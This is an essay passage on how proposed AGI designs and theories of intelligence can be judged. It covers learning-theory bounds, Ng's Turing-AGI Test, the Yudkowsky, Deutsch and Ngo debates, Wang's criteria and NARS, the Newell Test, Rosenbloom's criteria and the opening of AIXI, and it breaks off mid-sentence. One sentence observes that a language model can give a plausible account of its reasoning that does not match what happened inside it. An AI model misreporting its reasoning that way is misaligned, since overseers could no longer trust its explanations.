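Researchers have not always relied so heavily on performance to judge AI. In symbolic AI, the approach that Newell and Simon favoured, programs followed explicit rules, so researchers could trace how a program reached its answer. But the programs worked badly outside restricted settings, so there was little scope to improve their results on large benchmarks.

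Classical statistical learning used fairly simple models, such as linear classifiers and decision trees, and theorists could prove guarantees about them. One standard result is that, with at least 95% probability,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and b is the number of bits needed to specify any rule the program could learn. (The training examples must be independent samples from the same source as the new ones.) With 10,000 examples and 100-bit rules, the square root is 0.06. A program that gets 5% of its training examples wrong should then get at most about 11% of new ones wrong. The formula also shows that a more complex model needs more data to earn the same guarantee, so researchers had a theoretical reason to keep their models small.

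For a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, trained on a billion examples, the square root is about 2.4. The formula therefore guarantees only that the error rate will be below about 240%, which is true of any program. Yet larger networks often do better on new examples than smaller ones. Once researchers had enough data and computing power to exploit this, they could make progress without a theory that explained it. Nguyen concludes that the dominance of performance as a criterion is specific to the deep learning period and may not last.

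He expects that AI could become more general in the same way, without a scientific theory of intelligence, if people can agree on what to measure. (He thinks that giving such a system the right aims will take more understanding.)

### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who also founded an online teaching company, suggested what to measure at the start of 2026. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, calls his proposal the Turing-AGI Test. It has these steps:

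1. A judge designs a work assignment that lasts several days, and keeps it secret until the test.
2. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets access to a computer with an internet connection and software such as a web browser and Zoom.
3. The subject goes through any training the judge has planned, for example as a call-centre operator.
4. The subject does the job, such as taking calls, and gets feedback along the way.
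5. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng keeps the assignment secret because developers tend to tune their systems to published benchmarks, if only indirectly. He prefers to test work rather than conversation because programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran Turing's test, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. Wang, who defines intelligence by how a system improves with experience, should also like the training period. However, a system that already knew how to run a call centre could pass without learning anything.

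Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and success in one job is weak evidence of that. A system that can do 90% of the jobs a judge might choose has a 90% chance of passing a test on one picked at random. Its chance of passing ten such tests in a row is about 35% (0.9¹⁰), and its chance of passing twenty is about 12%. Ng does not specify how many tests a system should pass, but requiring enough to be convincing would be expensive, because each job takes several days and needs a skilled person for comparison.

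Ng would welcome a competition in which every system failed. He thinks businesses quietly lower the standard for AGI so they can claim to be close to it, and that a public failure would make expectations more realistic. Lighthill had compared predictions with results for much the same reason.

### Whether AI has neglected theory

Wang objects that a field which judges everything by results neglects theory. He calls the prevailing attitude "theoretical nihilism", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an online set of notes on his chapter about theories of AI. He argues that researchers have not tried hard enough to find a theory of AI because they know one is hard to establish. Some hold that such a theory is impossible by definition, because people stop calling a process AI as soon as they understand it. But this argument is only about the word "AI", since a good theory of how machines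 can understand speech would be just as useful under another name.

In the 1970s, McCarthy complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and writes a paper announcing it, often without a coherent account of how the program works. He objected that a newsletter printed the scores of computer chess games as if nobody could examine the programs that played them. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, so that the next one could play better.

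Others complain about the waste. In an article for *Communications of the ACM*, the journalist Karen Emslie asked researchers why theory matters if people can get results without it. The theoretical physicist Adriano Barra replied that trial and error is grossly inefficient. Without a theory, people choose the size of each layer in a neural network by trying different numbers until something works, which wastes time and electricity.

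Competition for high scores may also narrow the range of ideas that people try. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites an argument by Koch and Peterson that researchers who need a record score to publish in the best venues will make small improvements to proven methods. Several other approaches to machine learning faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson argue that this happened partly because benchmarks favour methods that improve with scale.

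The usual reply is that the results came anyway. Lighthill counted speech recognition and machine translation among the field's worst disappointments, and millions of people now use both every day. Judging ideas by their results has also helped unpopular ones. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a lot of stigma, and that people only started to change their minds after striking results on a familiar benchmark. The benchmark was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its 2012 contest, a neural network got about 15% of the test images wrong, compared with about 26% for the best rival program.

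These successes show that AI can advance a long way without an agreed theory, but they don't rule out Barra's view that it could have got there more efficiently with one. They also don't help someone whose design for AGI is very different from today's neural networks. The makers of the 2012 network trained it on two graphics cards, so they could produce their result before asking anyone else to believe in their approach. A designer whose machine would take many people years to build, as ATRANS did, needs support long before there is a result to show.

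## The view that understanding must come before building

A designer who hasn't built an AGI may still be able to explain why a design would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AGI and its dangers since the early 2000s, and the physicist David Deutsch have both argued that nobody will succeed in building AGI without such an explanation. Yudkowsky thinks that people who lack the key idea will waste their time on clever ways around it. Deutsch thinks that programmers can't specify what an AGI should do until they have a theory of how minds create knowledge.

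Researchers who take this advice may go years with nothing to show. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky complained that AGI researchers respect people who have code, and give some credit to people who are ready to write it if someone will pay. He said that anyone who admits to not being ready loses status at once.

### How much an argument can establish

In the 2008 essay *Building Something Smarter*, Yudkowsky says designers can clearly get a very good idea of which designs will work before testing them. Some people, he writes, treat the opposite view almost as a religious principle, holding that nobody can know whether a design will work until someone tests it. He thinks this rule is useful because designers overlook flaws, hope for too much and deceive themselves. But a rule that guards against these mistakes doesn't limit what a good argument can establish.

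One reader replied that having a very good idea is different from knowing. Another thought this was only the difference between a probability of 1 and a probability slightly below 1. That is true, but the difference can matter a lot. If a machine needs ten parts to work and its designer is 95% sure of each, independently, the chance that they all work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99.9% per part, it would be 99%. So a designer may have a very good idea about every part and still need to test the whole machine.

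The same reader said that testing also shows whether one's best attempt is good enough to rely on. An argument that one design is better than another doesn't show whether the better one is good enough.

### The people who could not build a calculator

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Artificial Addition*, imagines people who evolved the ability to add and have no idea how they do it. Their calculators look up answers in a table that experts have typed in, for numbers from 0 to 100. Anyone who enters 200 + 200 gets an error message. People disagree about how to build a machine that can add any two numbers, and each proposal has something to be said for it:

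| Proposal | Why it looks reasonable to them |
|---|---|
| Store more facts | Each new fact lets the calculator answer another question |
| Have the machine learn from sets of apples | Experts can't type in enough facts, and children learn about numbers this way |
| Teach it language so that it can read the Web | People have already written down a great many sums |
| Evolve an adding machine | Evolution has produced creatures that can add |
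| Let arithmetic emerge from the bottom up | Attempts to design it from the top down have failed |
| Wait for more powerful computers | A brain has trillions of synapses, far more than a calculator has table entries |
| Scan a brain and simulate every neuron | Brains can add, so an accurate copy should too |
| Train a neural network | It resembles a brain, and its makers don't need to know how it adds |

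Other people in the parable doubt that anyone will succeed. One says that arithmetic is too hard for humans to ever understand. Another cites Gödel's theorem, which shows that no consistent set of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic, and concludes that the brain must use quantum physics to add. A third argues that creatures whose arithmetic was simple enough to copy would be too simple to build computers. The parable also includes a version of the philosopher John Searle's argument that a machine that follows rules for handling symbols doesn't understand them. After so many failures, these people can easily mistake their own ignorance for a fact about arithmetic.

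A machine that looks up sums in a table needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries for numbers from 0 to 100, and about a trillion for numbers up to a million. A machine that adds column by column needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it can add numbers of any length. Someone who understands why carrying works can prove that this design gives the right answer to every sum before anyone builds it. Someone who tested both machines only on numbers up to 100 could not tell which one can add numbers of any length.

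Yudkowsky concludes, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." He argues that people who see no reason why an idea would fail usually don't know what the obstacles are. He compares them to someone shooting blindfolded at a distant target and insisting that nobody can prove the shot will miss.

His example from real AI is a burglar alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that burglaries and earthquakes each happen independently on one night in 1,000, and that the alarm rings if either happens and never otherwise. When it rings, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1% to about 50%. If the owner then hears that there was an earthquake, the probability falls back to 0.1%. In ordinary logic, a new fact can never cancel a conclusion that already followed, so researchers devised dozens of special logics to handle such cases. Judea Pearl's graphical models, diagrams of what influences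 what with probabilities attached, give the right answer and show why the older logic could not.

Pearl's models are good evidence that an insight can replace years of patching. But they solve only one part of the problem of intelligence, and Yudkowsky does not show that the whole problem has a similarly compact solution.

### Why Deutsch thinks programmers need philosophy

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has no doubt that AGI is possible. In *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he reasons that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could emulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years, because its researchers held mistaken ideas about knowledge.

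Programmers usually begin by deciding what output they want. Someone writing a temperature converter, for example, can say what the right answer is for any input. But Deutsch thinks that the defining ability of people, and of any AGI, is to create new explanations. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a critical commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes his example of a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. If the programmers listed the explanations they would accept, none would be new, because the programmers would already have thought of them.

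Researchers could not avoid the need for understanding by evolving programs and keeping those that did best in the Turing test. The judges have to be able to think, so nobody could automate the judging without already having an AGI. Deutsch (2019) adds in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that a program isn't necessarily closer to being a person because the judge takes longer to decide. A 2025 test supports his point. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. That is not a good reason to think GPT-4.5 was more of a person than the humans were.

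Deutsch concludes that programmers need a theory of how minds create knowledge, and that the philosopher Karl Popper outlined one. According to Popper, people guess at explanations, criticise their guesses and discard the ones that fail. Deutsch rejects the common view that people derive theories from repeated experience, which philosophers call induction. He gives the example that he had seen calendar years beginning with 19 on thousands of days, but wasn't surprised when one began with 20.

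According to the LessWrong commentary, a computer could check proposed explanations of dark matter against astronomical data, even if nobody had thought of them before. This is a good reply to Deutsch's point about lists, since people can often recognise a solution they could not have found. But the difficulty remains, because exhaustive search is hopelessly slow and many bad explanations can be made to fit the data. Other readers thought Deutsch had attacked a crude form of induction. Solomonoff induction, the method by which AIXI weighs hypotheses, could work out from the years 1900 to 1999 that a digit goes up by one when the digit to its right passes from 9 to 0. However, like AIXI, it doesn't give programmers a quick way to find good hypotheses.

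Deutsch was optimistic about finding the missing theory. He argued that because humans can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, the information for how to do it must lie in the small genetic difference between them, and a single idea might be enough. A commenter pointed out that if thinking requires A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees already have A, B and C, then the genetic difference contains only D, but programmers would have to supply all four.

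Goertzel replied to Deutsch in 2012 with *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He blamed weak computers, a lack of money for AGI research, and the difficulty of integrating many complex components when the behaviour of the whole depends sensitively on each of them, rather than a missing philosophical idea. On his account, faster hardware should bring progress without a new theory of knowledge. Later events support him on hardware, but less clearly on integration, because the biggest advances came from training one general type of network on more and more data.

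### Theories that engineers could rely on

Outside AI, Yudkowsky is plainly right that people can sometimes judge a design before testing it. A heat engine turns heat into work, and physicists know the largest fraction of the heat that any such engine can use:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

where T_hot and T_cold are the temperatures, in kelvins, at which the engine takes in heat and gives it off. For an engine that works between 500 and 300 kelvins the limit is 40%. An engineer can therefore reject a design that promises 50% without looking at the rest of the drawing.

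American physicists took a bigger risk in 1945 with a uranium bomb that nobody had tested as a whole before its use in war. They trusted their calculations for this design, having measured how uranium behaves in the laboratory and tested the gun that fired one piece of it into another. They were less sure of their calculations for the plutonium bomb, which relied on the same theory of fission but needed explosives to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides, so they tested one in the New Mexico desert first.

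These engineers and physicists relied on theories that others had already tested on different objects. No comparable theory exists for intelligence. Probability theory is secure mathematics that describes how to weigh evidence, but it doesn't predict what a particular machine will learn with a given amount of computing power. The theory of evolution explains how brains came to exist but not how they solve problems. Anyone who now claims to know that a design for AGI will work must rely on a theory that is not yet as well tested as thermodynamics.

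### What would show a deep theory wrong

Yudkowsky believes that he has part of such a theory. In a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021, he relied heavily on expected utility theory. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(action) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

In expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest total value, weighted by their probability. Yudkowsky thinks this describes any sufficiently capable mind, roughly as thermodynamics describes any engine. Ngo asked him which successful predictions the theory had made in advance.

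Ngo worried about theories flexible enough to fit whatever happens. People have also proposed deep connections between AGI and capitalism, symbolic logic or cultural evolution. If an AGI killed everyone, he noted, someone who believed in the connection with capitalism could call it the latest example of capitalism becoming more destructive. An observation that is just as likely if the theory is false is not evidence for it. Ngo was happy for Yudkowsky to trust his own intuitions, but he wanted to know what other people should believe if they had no time to absorb them.

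A commenter restated the question, asking which parts of the theory could turn out to be false, and gave an example from computer science. Researchers have proved that certain kinds of argument can't settle whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Anyone can use these results to weed out attempted proofs. If Yudkowsky can see at a glance that a proposal will fail, he could likewise state the obstacle and let others try to find a way past it.

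One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that people who understand a deep enough theory can no longer imagine a coherent world in which it is false. Physicists can derive the conservation of energy from the fact that the laws of physics don't change over time. If an engine seemed to exceed the efficiency limit, they would look for a hidden source of energy before doubting thermodynamics. On this view, critics of expected utility theory should find the flawed step in the argument instead of asking for a track record.

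Ngo answered that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong person, and I think the comparison with physics supports his answer. Physicists derive the conservation of energy from well-tested laws, but nobody has comparably derived the behaviour of a trained neural network from expected utility theory.

Another defender did say what would count against the theory. If it applies to living things, evolution should have produced organisms that don't waste resources. When a biologist finds an organism that seems to waste them, the theory's supporters expect closer study to reveal an unnoticed use. If there were none, they would have to count that heavily against the theory. This answers Ngo, although a theory could pass many such tests on organisms and still give little help in choosing between two machine designs.

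### After large language models

*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a post by an admirer of *Artificial Addition*, admits that the parable has aged badly. Three of the proposals the parable mocks are storing a huge number of facts, learning the relations between them from examples, and collecting the facts by reading the Web. Together, these come close to how companies made large language models. The parable's advocates of neural networks and bigger computers also look fairly sensible now.

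The post also explains where the comparison fails. Language is much more complicated than addition, so teaching a machine to read would be an absurdly indirect way to get it to do arithmetic. But using language is itself part of intelligence, and people have written down much of what they know, including how to reason, so learning from text may be one of the more direct routes to a general machine.

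The success of these models is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that an idea won't work until someone knows that it will. Their makers had some insight, since they had to find network structures that kept improving with size, but they did not know beforehand which abilities would result. This does not affect the claim in *Building Something Smarter*, which is only that designers can sometimes know in advance. Yudkowsky now presents understanding mainly as a condition for building AGI safely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, and argue that it is dangerous to build powerful minds that nobody understands.

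Deutsch has changed his mind less. After the release of ChatGPT, in a conversation that Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he called such programs useful but saw no sign of AGI. He said that, given large enough computers, the real problem is to create the knowledge needed to write an AGI program. He also argued that nobody can safely limit in advance what a creative machine may think about. In 1900 no one would have guessed that uranium would be a source of electricity, and a machine unable to think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

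One of his followers argues in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* that language models only remix their training text and never originate explanatory theories. If so, AGI still needs a breakthrough in philosophy. But the claim about language models concerns their output, so people can check it against each new model without first settling any philosophical question.

On 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman put a test of this kind to Deutsch. Altman imagined a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him as saying that the model could also tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch accepted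 that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

His answer is consistent with his view in 2019, when he expected people to recognise an AGI when they saw one but thought this would not help them create it. It still gives behaviour a larger role than his argument for philosophy might suggest, because the model's story would itself be output. A language model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that doesn't match what happened inside it. This mismatch would not matter to anyone who defines AGI by capability, as *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) does.

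Deutsch's answer also means his own theory could be refuted. If developers got such a GPT-8 by training a larger network on more data, without any theory of how minds create knowledge, he would have to accept that they had built an AGI before anyone understood how to build one.

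## The view that theories can be judged by stated criteria

Yudkowsky and Deutsch both wanted an explanation of intelligence before anyone builds it, but each had his own explanation in mind. Choosing between rival explanations requires a standard that doesn't come from one of the rivals. A few researchers have therefore listed in advance the criteria a good theory of intelligence should meet, so that others can check any theory against the list.

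### Wang's three criteria

Wang (2012), in *Theories of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes three criteria for a theory of AGI:

- Correctness: the available evidence supports the theory.
- Concreteness: the theory helps people to solve problems, which here means that it tells them how to build a machine.
- Compactness: the theory is simple.

Theories in natural science are mostly descriptive, because they start from observations, explain them and predict new ones. Theories in mathematics and engineering are mostly normative, because they start from assumptions and derive conclusions that anyone who accepts the assumptions should also accept. Wang thinks a theory of AGI must both describe human intelligence and prescribe how to build machine intelligence. To connect the two, it needs an account of intelligence in general that doesn't depend on the details of brains or computers.

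Wang judges whether a theory is correct by findings about the human mind from psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and anthropology. A mathematical proof doesn't make a theory correct in this sense unless its axioms are true of intelligence. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber assumes that the environment follows probabilities a computer could calculate, arguing that nobody could formally specify it otherwise. Wang objects that an assumption chosen for convenience may turn the problem into one about something other than intelligence.

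Researchers also have to choose which evidence to use. Psychologists use IQ tests to study how people differ, and take for granted the abilities people share, such as understanding the test's instructions. AI researchers need to reproduce those shared abilities, so Wang thinks giving a computer an IQ test is unhelpful. He rejects definitions of intelligence so strict that only humans could qualify, and ones so loose that every existing computer does. Between these extremes, each theorist has to specify which features of the mind are essential. Evidence against a theory makes it less correct, but seldom refutes it completely.

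Concreteness rules out theories whose concepts are so vague that they can explain anything. It also counts against AIXI, which no computer can run. But Wang doesn't require a new machine to be good at solving problems. If a theory defines intelligence as the ability to learn, a machine built on it may at first be able to do very little, like a baby.

A compact theory derives most of its content from a few basic ideas. Wang complains that many designs are collections of modules for functions such as reasoning, learning and perception, with no principle explaining why the designer divided the mind that way. Reasoning and learning might be two aspects of one process, in which case building them separately is a mistake from the start.

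Wang thinks people should prefer simple theories only because they are easier to use, check and revise. Many scientists prefer them because they think simple theories are more likely to be true, which Wang denies. A shopper can likewise choose the cheaper of two similar products without believing that cheap products are usually better. If Wang is right, a theory's compactness is no reason to expect that a machine based on it will work.

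Simplicity may still help indirectly. Suppose a theory with nothing to adjust correctly predicts the results of ten experiments, each with two equally likely outcomes. The chance of doing this by luck is 1 in 1,024. Another theory has ten yes-or-no settings, which its author chose after seeing the results, so it would have fitted any results. Both theories match the data perfectly, but the match is much better evidence for the first one.

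### Wang's theory by his own standards

Wang leaves his own theory out of the chapter, but readers can apply the criteria to it. He defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. A machine that fits this definition has limited memory and processing power, and it must respond in time and handle questions and information nobody prepared it for.

His program NARS attaches two numbers to each belief:

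frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

where w is the amount of evidence about the belief, w⁺ is the amount in its favour, and k is a constant, usually 1. If NARS has learned about ten swans, nine of them white, its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. After a hundred swans, ninety of them white, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is about 0.99. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change the belief.

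The theory starts well on correctness, since people do have limited time and memory and often face situations they know little about. Wang gives the ability to cope with these limits as an example of an obvious feature that every theory of intelligence should include. But a rat in an unfamiliar maze also adapts with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang accepts that animals are intelligent, which leaves open how much his theory explains about the abilities that people have and rats lack. Because his criterion allows each theory to define which features are essential, a critic who thinks these abilities matter most can't use it to show that the theory is incorrect.

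NARS does better on concreteness, because programmers can turn the theory into working code. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctoral dissertation on the system in 1995, a demonstration of version 4.1 in 2000, and a paper on the open-source version, OpenNARS, in 2016. He and his colleagues have written about using this approach in medical diagnosis and in warning drivers of collisions. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence Chapter 6. Community and Science*, a concrete enough theory can guide people in building systems that do exactly what the theory specifies as intelligence. A working copy of NARS therefore shows that people can build what Wang specified, though they can still disagree about whether it is intelligence.

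The theory is also fairly compact, since Wang tries to derive reasoning, learning and much else from one assumption about limited knowledge and resources. But the assumption doesn't determine some things, such as the value of k.

So Wang's theory does quite well on at least two of his criteria. Yet he wrote in the same chapter that no existing unified theory, including his own, was mature or convincing enough to gain wide acceptance in the field.

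### The Newell Test

Allen Newell, who proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis with Simon, wanted psychologists to aim for theories of the whole mind. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), he complained that they kept reducing questions about the mind to choices between two options, such as whether people search their memories one item at a time or all at once. In the parlour game, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object from about a million (2²⁰). Newell saw no sign that psychologists' answers were accumulating in this way, because experiments rarely settled a question and nobody combined the results. He suggested that researchers build complete models of how people do a task, study one complex task thoroughly, or write a single program that could do many tasks.

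Newell later published two overlapping lists of 13 criteria that the architecture of the human mind must satisfy. In 2003 two developers of ACT-R, an architecture that models human thought with stored facts and if–then rules, condensed his lists to 12 criteria and suggested how to assess each one. They called the result the Newell Test and applied it to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, a family of neural network models that became prominent in the 1980s.

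| Criterion | What the theory has to do | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Compute almost any function, with some failures | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Respond as fast as people do | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Produce behaviour that would be useful in the real world | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge base | Keep working well as its knowledge grows | Worse | Mixed |
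| Dynamic behaviour | Cope with a changing, unpredictable environment | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Make everyday inferences, metaphors and analogies | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Take a test such as answering questions about a passage | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Explain what phenomena related to consciousness are for | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Produce the main kinds of human learning | Better | Better |
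| Development | Account for how abilities develop in childhood | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Relate to human evolution and to other species | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Match its components to brain structures | Best | Worse |

These grades compare a theory's record on one criterion with its own record on the other eleven. Each theory had to get one "best", four "betters", two "mixed" grades, four "worses" and one "worst". A strong theory and a weak one would therefore receive the same set, so the grades don't show which theory is better. ACT-R's developers originally planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone. After reviewers persuaded them to include a second theory, they changed the scheme because they didn't think they should grade their own theory in competition with another. They hoped the grades would show each side what to work on.

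The test can still expose a bad theory. Newell complained that psychologists proposed limits on short-term memory without checking whether a person with those limits could function intelligently. A theory might correctly predict how well people remember a list in the laboratory but also imply that they can't follow a story. Researchers can spot that problem without building a machine. ACT-R could be shown wrong in a similar way, because it assigns fixed times to seeing and moving, which implies that nobody can see something and press a button in response in less than a tenth of a second.

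Other criteria are much weaker. Newell considered flexible behaviour the most important, by which he meant the ability to compute almost any function. A laptop also has this ability. The developers of ACT-R added that the theory should make some functions harder to compute than others and should sometimes fail, as people do. They admitted that they had no satisfactory measure for development or evolution and had to rely largely on judgement.

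Large language models are also neural networks, although their architecture differs from those of classical connectionism. They store a great deal of knowledge and easily answer questions about a passage, which is the check the Newell Test proposed for language. A funder in 2003 who took connectionism's low grade for knowledge as a forecast would have been badly wrong about neural networks. The grades were based on what researchers had already achieved, but a funder also needs to know what they could achieve with a better architecture and far more computing power.

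### Rosenbloom's graph

Rosenbloom arranges his criteria in a graph, with arrows that show which criteria depend on which. The main one is acceptance by the relevant scientific community, and it depends directly on four others:

- Fidelity is how accurately the theory fits the facts, and how well evidence supports its parts.
- Lawfulness is how far the theory consists of general principles that fit together.
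- Usability is how well people and computers can work with the theory. It should cover the questions they want to answer, give the answers in a reasonable time and be clear.
- Beauty combines clarity with what Rosenbloom calls exuberance, meaning that a small theory accounts for a great deal.

He lists comprehensiveness alongside acceptance as a criterion, meaning whether the theory covers the whole of its subject. A theory of AGI would have to cover everything general intelligence requires.

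Rosenbloom uses these criteria to compare large language models with cognitive architectures, which are designs for whole minds with separate parts for functions such as memory, learning and decision-making. ACT-R is one of them. Rosenbloom has worked on two others, Soar and Sigma. He judges the bare architectures first, and then the complete systems with all their knowledge or trained parameters. On most of the criteria the advantage changes sides:

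| Criterion | Better architecture | Better complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Language models | Cognitive |
| Clarity | Language models | Cognitive |
| Speed and feasibility of computing answers | Language models | Cognitive, with many qualifications |
| Completeness | Cognitive | Language models |
| Power (how much the theory covers) | Cognitive | Language models |
| Comprehensiveness | Cognitive | Language models |

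A cognitive architecture may need a long description or a large body of code to specify it, while a language model needs only a few equations. But in the complete systems, people can read the cognitive system's symbols and rules much more easily than the language model's parameters.

Cognitive architectures usually have more kinds of memory, learning and reasoning than language models. But people have given them little knowledge, so each complete system can handle only a limited range of tasks. A language model learns from so much text that it can attempt almost anything. Language models can therefore all attempt the same questions, while each cognitive architecture has its own gaps. Rosenbloom thinks this is why benchmarks work for language models and have never worked well for cognitive architectures.

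Part of the reversal comes from a change in what Rosenbloom measures. He judges the power of an architecture by its range of abilities, such as planning and learning, and the power of a system by the range of problems it can deal with. An architecture with a planning mechanism counts as able to plan even if no system built on it can plan a holiday. He also admits that it's unclear how much of a language model's success is due to its architecture and how much to its training.

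He does not rank either language models or cognitive systems higher on fidelity. Complete language models are easier to test across many subjects than complete cognitive systems, but they often state falsehoods with confidence, and no system of either kind is highly accurate across a broad range of domains.

The reversal makes it hard to judge a theory before building it, because only the architecture is available to judge at that stage. In 2017, a reader using Rosenbloom's criteria would have found the transformer clear and elegant, but lacking mechanisms that a mind seems to need. That reader would have judged a cognitive architecture such as Soar more comprehensive, but complete systems built on the transformer later surpassed such architectures in comprehensiveness. Rosenbloom still counts the lack of deliberate reasoning and of continued learning during use as gaps in the transformer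 architecture. Developers have since narrowed the first gap by training models to reason at length before they answer, but a model's parameters still don't normally change while people use it.

### Testing the Common Model on the brain

The 2021 brain study is the best evidence that an architecture alone can pass a demanding test of fidelity. Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model of Cognition, which is based on what ACT-R, Soar and Sigma have in common. The model divides the mind into perception, motor control, working memory, long-term memory for facts and long-term memory for skills. Information passes between most of these parts through working memory.

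A diagram like this can be wrong about the brain. Once researchers have matched each part to a set of brain regions, the diagram implies which regions influence one another directly. A rival diagram connects the same regions differently, and measurements of brain activity can favour one over the other. Rosenbloom reports that the Common Model beat its rivals, but he has a stake in the result because he was one of the three researchers who proposed the model.

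People who model behaviour with a complete system can often improve the fit by giving the system different knowledge. Nobody could have done that with the Common Model, because it came with no knowledge. It also began as an account of thinking, so its success with brain circuits is more impressive than another success with the behaviour it was meant to explain.

But a model can be a poor description and still beat rivals that are worse. The result also doesn't help in choosing between ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, since all three agree with the Common Model. In Wang's terms, the study makes the Common Model more correct as an account of human minds without making it more concrete. An engineer still wouldn't know how the memory for facts should find the right fact among millions, or how the machine should acquire its skills. A monkey's brain also has circuits for perception, memory and action, so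 the right general layout is probably not enough for human intelligence.

Rosenbloom himself warns that designs on paper, including the Common Model, can easily be ambiguous. Two programmers might follow the same description and write programs that behave quite differently. He values implementation partly because it forces people to settle what the description means. The Common Model could undergo its test before anyone had implemented it, but someone who wants to know whether a machine will work needs those ambiguities resolved.

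### Why the verdict depends on the judge

Even if everyone agreed how well each theory does on each criterion, they would still have to combine the results. Wang and Goertzel say only that Wang's three criteria should be balanced against each other. In his chapter, Wang suggests thinking of a theory's overall score as the product of its three scores, although nobody has a way to measure them yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two theories score as follows:

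| | Correctness | Concreteness | Compactness | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 1.9 |
| Theory B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.5 |

Theory B wins if the judge multiplies the scores, but Theory A wins if the judge adds them. Wang prefers multiplication because he thinks a theory that is terrible in one respect can be useless however good it is in the others. This reasoning makes sense for correctness and concreteness, since nobody can use a false theory or one that gives no instructions. It is less convincing for compactness. An investor who wants to know whether a machine will work might ignore compactness, and would then prefer Theory A by 0.81 to 0.25.

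Researchers disagree about how simple a theory should be. Rosenbloom contrasts researchers who think like physicists, such as Hutter, and want as few mechanisms as possible, with those who think more like biologists, such as Goertzel, and are comfortable with many. Evolution did not have to keep the brain simple, so a complicated design might be closer to the truth. Someone who marks a design down for being complicated has assumed an answer to one of the questions in dispute.

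Simplicity also counts more than once in Rosenbloom's graph. A smaller theory is clearer, which makes it more usable and more beautiful. It is also more exuberant, which adds to its beauty again. This does no harm in a qualitative guide, which is how he offers the graph, but anyone turning it into a score would have to decide whether to count simplicity once or three times.

The criteria can also conflict. Rosenbloom notes that some researchers sacrifice accuracy for breadth, hoping to correct the details later. The developers of ACT-R have usually preferred to get human behaviour right in one area at a time. Centaur, a language model trained further on psychological experiments, combines broad coverage with a closer fit to human behaviour, but its principles are hard to read from its parameters. A psychologist who wants to understand people may consider this a serious failure, while an engineer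 who wants a capable machine may hardly care.

Acceptance is an odd criterion to put at the top. Rosenbloom puts it there because a theory needs acceptance to have any influence, but influence doesn't make a theory right. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades after he proposed it in 1912, though he was right that the continents move. Someone who asks whether a theory of AGI is valid wants to know whether researchers have good reason to accept it. Their acceptance is useful evidence if they reached it by checking the theory's fidelity and the other criteria, but much weaker evidence if they are mostly following their colleagues.

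## The view that a design can be proved optimal

Judges who agree on all the criteria can still disagree about how to weigh them. A mathematical proof leaves less room for disagreement, because anyone who accepts its assumptions must accept its conclusion. Marcus Hutter and others have tried to prove that one design for a general agent, AIXI, is the best possible. If such a proof holds, we can know that AIXI would act well without building it.

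### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter's agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule that picks an action after any history of actions and percepts. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each percept after any such history. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it combines all the ones that a computer program could describe:

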